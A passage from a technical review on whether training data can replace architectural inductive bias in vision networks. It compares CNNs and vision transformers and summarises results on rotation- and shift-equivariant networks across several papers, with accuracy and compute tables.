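The best-known argument that data can replace architecture comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformer scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. The researchers then trained a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar speed on random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of 303 million labelled images. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more.

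Trained on all of JFT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same images, and used about a quarter of the computing time. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *Scaling MLPs* (2023) extends the claim to fully connected networks without convolution or attention. It finds that enough scale makes up for their weak inductive bias, and that they do best when more of the computation goes into extra examples.

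A vision transformer still has part of convolution's inductive bias, because it applies the same weights to every patch. It mostly gives up locality, since its attention layers can combine information from the whole image from the start. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence that data can replace locality than that data can replace weight sharing.

The ResNet was also an old design by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt and reports that this newer CNN matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size after both had trained on a larger version of ImageNet. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a family of CNNs called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. The table compares their largest NFNet with published transformers on ImageNet accuracy and estimated training time, measured in core hours on the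 same type of Google chip.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the transformers trained on an earlier version of the collection with 3 billion images, and the NFNets were optimised for this chip and run less well on others. But it shows no sign that convolution limits a network's performance when data are plentiful. The crossover that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found probably arose partly because their CNN was an older design.

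Recent comparisons on scientific images differ on whether pretraining helps CNNs as well as transformers. In *Vision Transformers for Cosmological Fields* (2025), which estimates properties of the universe from maps of how matter bends light, transformers matched CNNs only with enough training data or with pretraining. Pretraining made almost no difference to the CNNs. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), pretraining greatly improved both kinds of network on microscope images of cells. Without it, CNNs did not clearly outperform transformers. The best single pretrained model was a CNN, EfficientNet-B5.

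### A network built for quarter-turns

CNNs and transformers differ in so many ways that comparing them does little to isolate the effect of any one assumption. Adding a single symmetry to an existing network is a cleaner test. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) does this for quarter-turns, which only rearrange the pixels of a square image and so need no interpolation.

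ConvNeXt-C4 is a version of ConvNeXt-Small, whose last layer produces 768 features per image. ConvNeXt-C4 arranges these as 192 features in each of four orientations. As in the group convolutions described under flips, each filter has four rotated copies that share weights, so rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the feature maps and moves the four orientations round by one place. The final classifier reads all four in order, so it can still use the fact that photographs are usually upright. ConvNeXt-C4 has 8.4 million parameters, compared with 50.3 million for ConvNeXt-Small.

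Hölzl and colleagues trained both networks on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, with three runs each. They also trained the original on randomly rotated images. In a second experiment, they pretrained both networks on ImageNet, then trained them for 30 epochs on each dataset. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest.

| Dataset | Original | Original, turned images | Equivariant | Original, pretrained | Equivariant, pretrained |
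|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.13% | 47.03% | 71.35% | 95.68% | 94.32% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.13% | 16.03% | 57.00% | 86.30% | 82.20% |
| Office-Home | 54.72% | 39.86% | 65.77% | 87.77% | 86.50% |
| Caltech-256 | 54.76% | 42.69% | 67.82% | 93.66% | 91.46% |
| SUN397 | 35.79% | 25.05% | 38.53% | 66.99% | 62.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.07% | 60.79% | 75.67% | 70.03% | 62.49% |
| MINC-2500 | 64.13% | 63.10% | 67.55% | 84.21% | 80.80% |
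| Food-101 | 69.41% | 68.90% | 78.95% | 85.23% | 84.06% |
| PCam | 83.18% | 82.47% | 85.02% | 90.37% | 90.01% |

Without pretraining, the equivariant network was more accurate on every dataset, by 10.3 points on average. Training the original network on rotated images lowered its accuracy on every dataset, by 7.7 points on average. The test photographs were upright, so three quarters of the augmented training images had orientations absent from the test set, and the number of epochs stayed the same. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on the three largest datasets, including PCam, whose tissue slides have no natural orientation.

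### Dataset size and the break-even point

The equivariant network's advantage shrank as the datasets grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted the line

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of training images. It predicts a gain of about 14 points for 10,000 images, 4 points for 100,000, and none at about 267,000.

The break-even figure is a rough estimate. The line is fitted to nine different datasets, not to increasingly large samples of one dataset, so size is mixed up with content and difficulty. Food-101 has more images than SUN397 but gained 9.5 points, compared with 2.7 for SUN397. Leaving out Aircraft reduces the slope from 9.72 to 6.23 points per tenfold increase in dataset size. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer and a version of it equivariant to quarter-turns, the average gain was again about 10 points, but the trend with dataset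 size was statistically significant only when they left out Aircraft.

Pretraining reversed the result, and the original network led on all nine datasets, by 2.8 points on average. Something may have gone wrong on CIFAR-100, where the equivariant network did 13 points worse with pretraining than without it. Leaving out that dataset reduces the average lead to 2.3 points. Pretraining helped the original network most on the datasets where built-in symmetry had helped most, which suggests that the two supply some of the same knowledge.

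It is less clear that symmetry itself produced the gain when training from scratch. The original network's 50 million parameters may be too many for a few thousand images, and the equivariant network has a sixth as many. When Hölzl and colleagues switched to a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.8 to 4.8 points. They take this as a hint that larger equivariant networks would gain more, but the drop would also make sense if the original was too large. Their main argument against that explanation is that the result depends on how the classifier uses the features. A version that combines the four orientations into features that do not change when the image turns has the same number of parameters but was 5 points less accurate. However, this compares two equivariant networks, so it cannot show why both differ from the original. The equivariant network was also trained with a learning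 rate about three times as high as the original's.

A dataset's symmetry did not predict the gain. Hölzl and colleagues measured this symmetry by training a classifier to tell original images from rotated ones. Aircraft, whose pictures have the clearest orientation, gained 27.9 points, while the tissue slides in PCam gained 1.8. Upright photographs contain edges and textures at many angles, and shared filters can learn these from fewer examples. But PCam is also the largest dataset, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of symmetry from that of dataset size.

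### Symmetry at larger budgets

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested whether built-in symmetry does more than save data, using a physics problem with practically unlimited data. The network receives the shapes of several rigid objects at two moments and predicts where gravity and collisions will have moved them by the next. The laws of motion stay the same if the whole scene is moved, turned or mirrored, as long as the direction of gravity turns with it.

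They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a budget of C operations, the lowest error each could reach followed the curves

1.03 / C^0.268 (ordinary) and 0.14 / C^0.236 (equivariant).

The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's throughout the tested range. At its rate of improvement, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error. If extrapolated, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is far outside the tested range, and the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error.

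With a limited dataset, the equivariant network's lead was much larger, but data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary network could train for thousands of epochs. Augmentation hurt ConvNeXt, but the tasks differ. In the physical problem, a transformed scene is as likely to occur as the original, whereas transforming a photograph preserves its label but can make the image less typical. Hölzl and colleagues also trained for at most 300 epochs, which may have been too few for augmentation to help.

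Brehmer and colleagues measured compute as a theoretical count of operations, but in their experiments two networks with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The equivariant transformer ran less efficiently, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of its advantage. They also tested only one problem, using about a million times less compute than the largest language models of the time.

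For photographs, the best case for built-in symmetry comes from Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*. They extended the sum-and-difference method for mirrored features to all eight combinations of flips and quarter-turns. The C features of each token split into four groups of C/8, and one group of C/2 that needs a single C/4 × C/4 matrix applied twice. A linear layer then takes

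4 × (C/8)² + 2 × (C/4)² = 3C²/16

multiplications instead of C². They trained these transformers on ImageNet with an existing recipe and without tuning it. In the hybrid version, only the first half of the layers is equivariant. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the test images are randomly rotated.

| ViT-H/14 | Accuracy | Billions of operations | Images per second | Change on rotated images |
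|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 167.8 | 569 | −12.6 points |
| Invariant | 84.7% | 104.0 | 657 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 85.0% | 102.3 | 660 | −13.4 points |

The equivariant networks matched the ordinary network on 1.3 million images while using about 40% less computation. That dataset is about five times the break-even size that Hölzl and colleagues estimated, so the break-even size depends on the network's design and training recipe. Hybrids were usually slightly more accurate than invariant versions, which Nordström and colleagues attribute to ImageNet's photographs being upright.

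Some reported gains depend on a weak baseline. In *REViT* (2026), a transformer equivariant to quarter-turns and flips reached 79.27% on ImageNet after 300 epochs from scratch, against 72.08% for an ordinary ViT-Small. The ViT-Small had trained on rotated images, which probably lowered its accuracy on upright ones. In Chou's experiments with random crops, a small vision transformer reached 79.8% after 300 epochs.

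### Accurate answers and stable answers

A symmetry can make a network more accurate, more stable, or both. Hölzl and colleagues also measured how often rotating the image by a quarter-turn left the prediction unchanged. The accuracies below are averages over the nine datasets, without pretraining.

| Network | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3% | 66% |
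| Original, turned images | 49.5% | 90% |
| Equivariant | 67.5% | 69% |
| Equivariant, invariant features | 62.5% | 100% by design |

The most accurate network was almost as unstable as the original because its classifier uses orientation. When Hölzl and colleagues averaged the classifier's weights over the four orientations, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.9 points for the pretrained version. Augmentation made the original network much more stable but also the least accurate of the four. Building in the invariance gave complete stability and, on average, 13 points more accuracy than teaching it through augmentation.

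Built-in symmetry also beat learned symmetry in a network that reads an image's patches as a sequence. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary and rotation-equivariant versions of this network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Strong rotation augmentation lowered the ordinary version's accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% across the four quarter-turns. The equivariant version's accuracy stayed between 88.44% and 88.58% under every augmentation setting.

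Learning makes networks more stable even when stability is not a training objective. Gruver and colleagues found that a larger dataset, a larger model or a better training recipe reduced the equivariance error more than Zhang's BlurPool did. But the networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap widened on images unlike the training data. This matches what Azulay and Weiss found when they shifted atypical photographs by one pixel.

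### From turns to shifts

Both networks in the quarter-turn experiment use convolution, so the experiment does not test whether data can replace weight sharing across positions. ConvNeXt's strides prevent it from being strictly translation-equivariant, although Hölzl and colleagues describe it that way. Quarter-turns are also rarer than shifts in photographs, which are nearly always upright. Objects do appear in different places, though photographers tend to centre them.

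The closest equivalent for shifts is the alias-free transformer. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary version when both were trained from scratch on small datasets, the setting in which symmetry to quarter-turns had helped most. An ordinary transformer already shares its weights across patches, so it probably has most of the accuracy that shift symmetry can provide. On ImageNet, the alias-free version's guaranteed shift symmetry improved stability but not accuracy on unshifted images.
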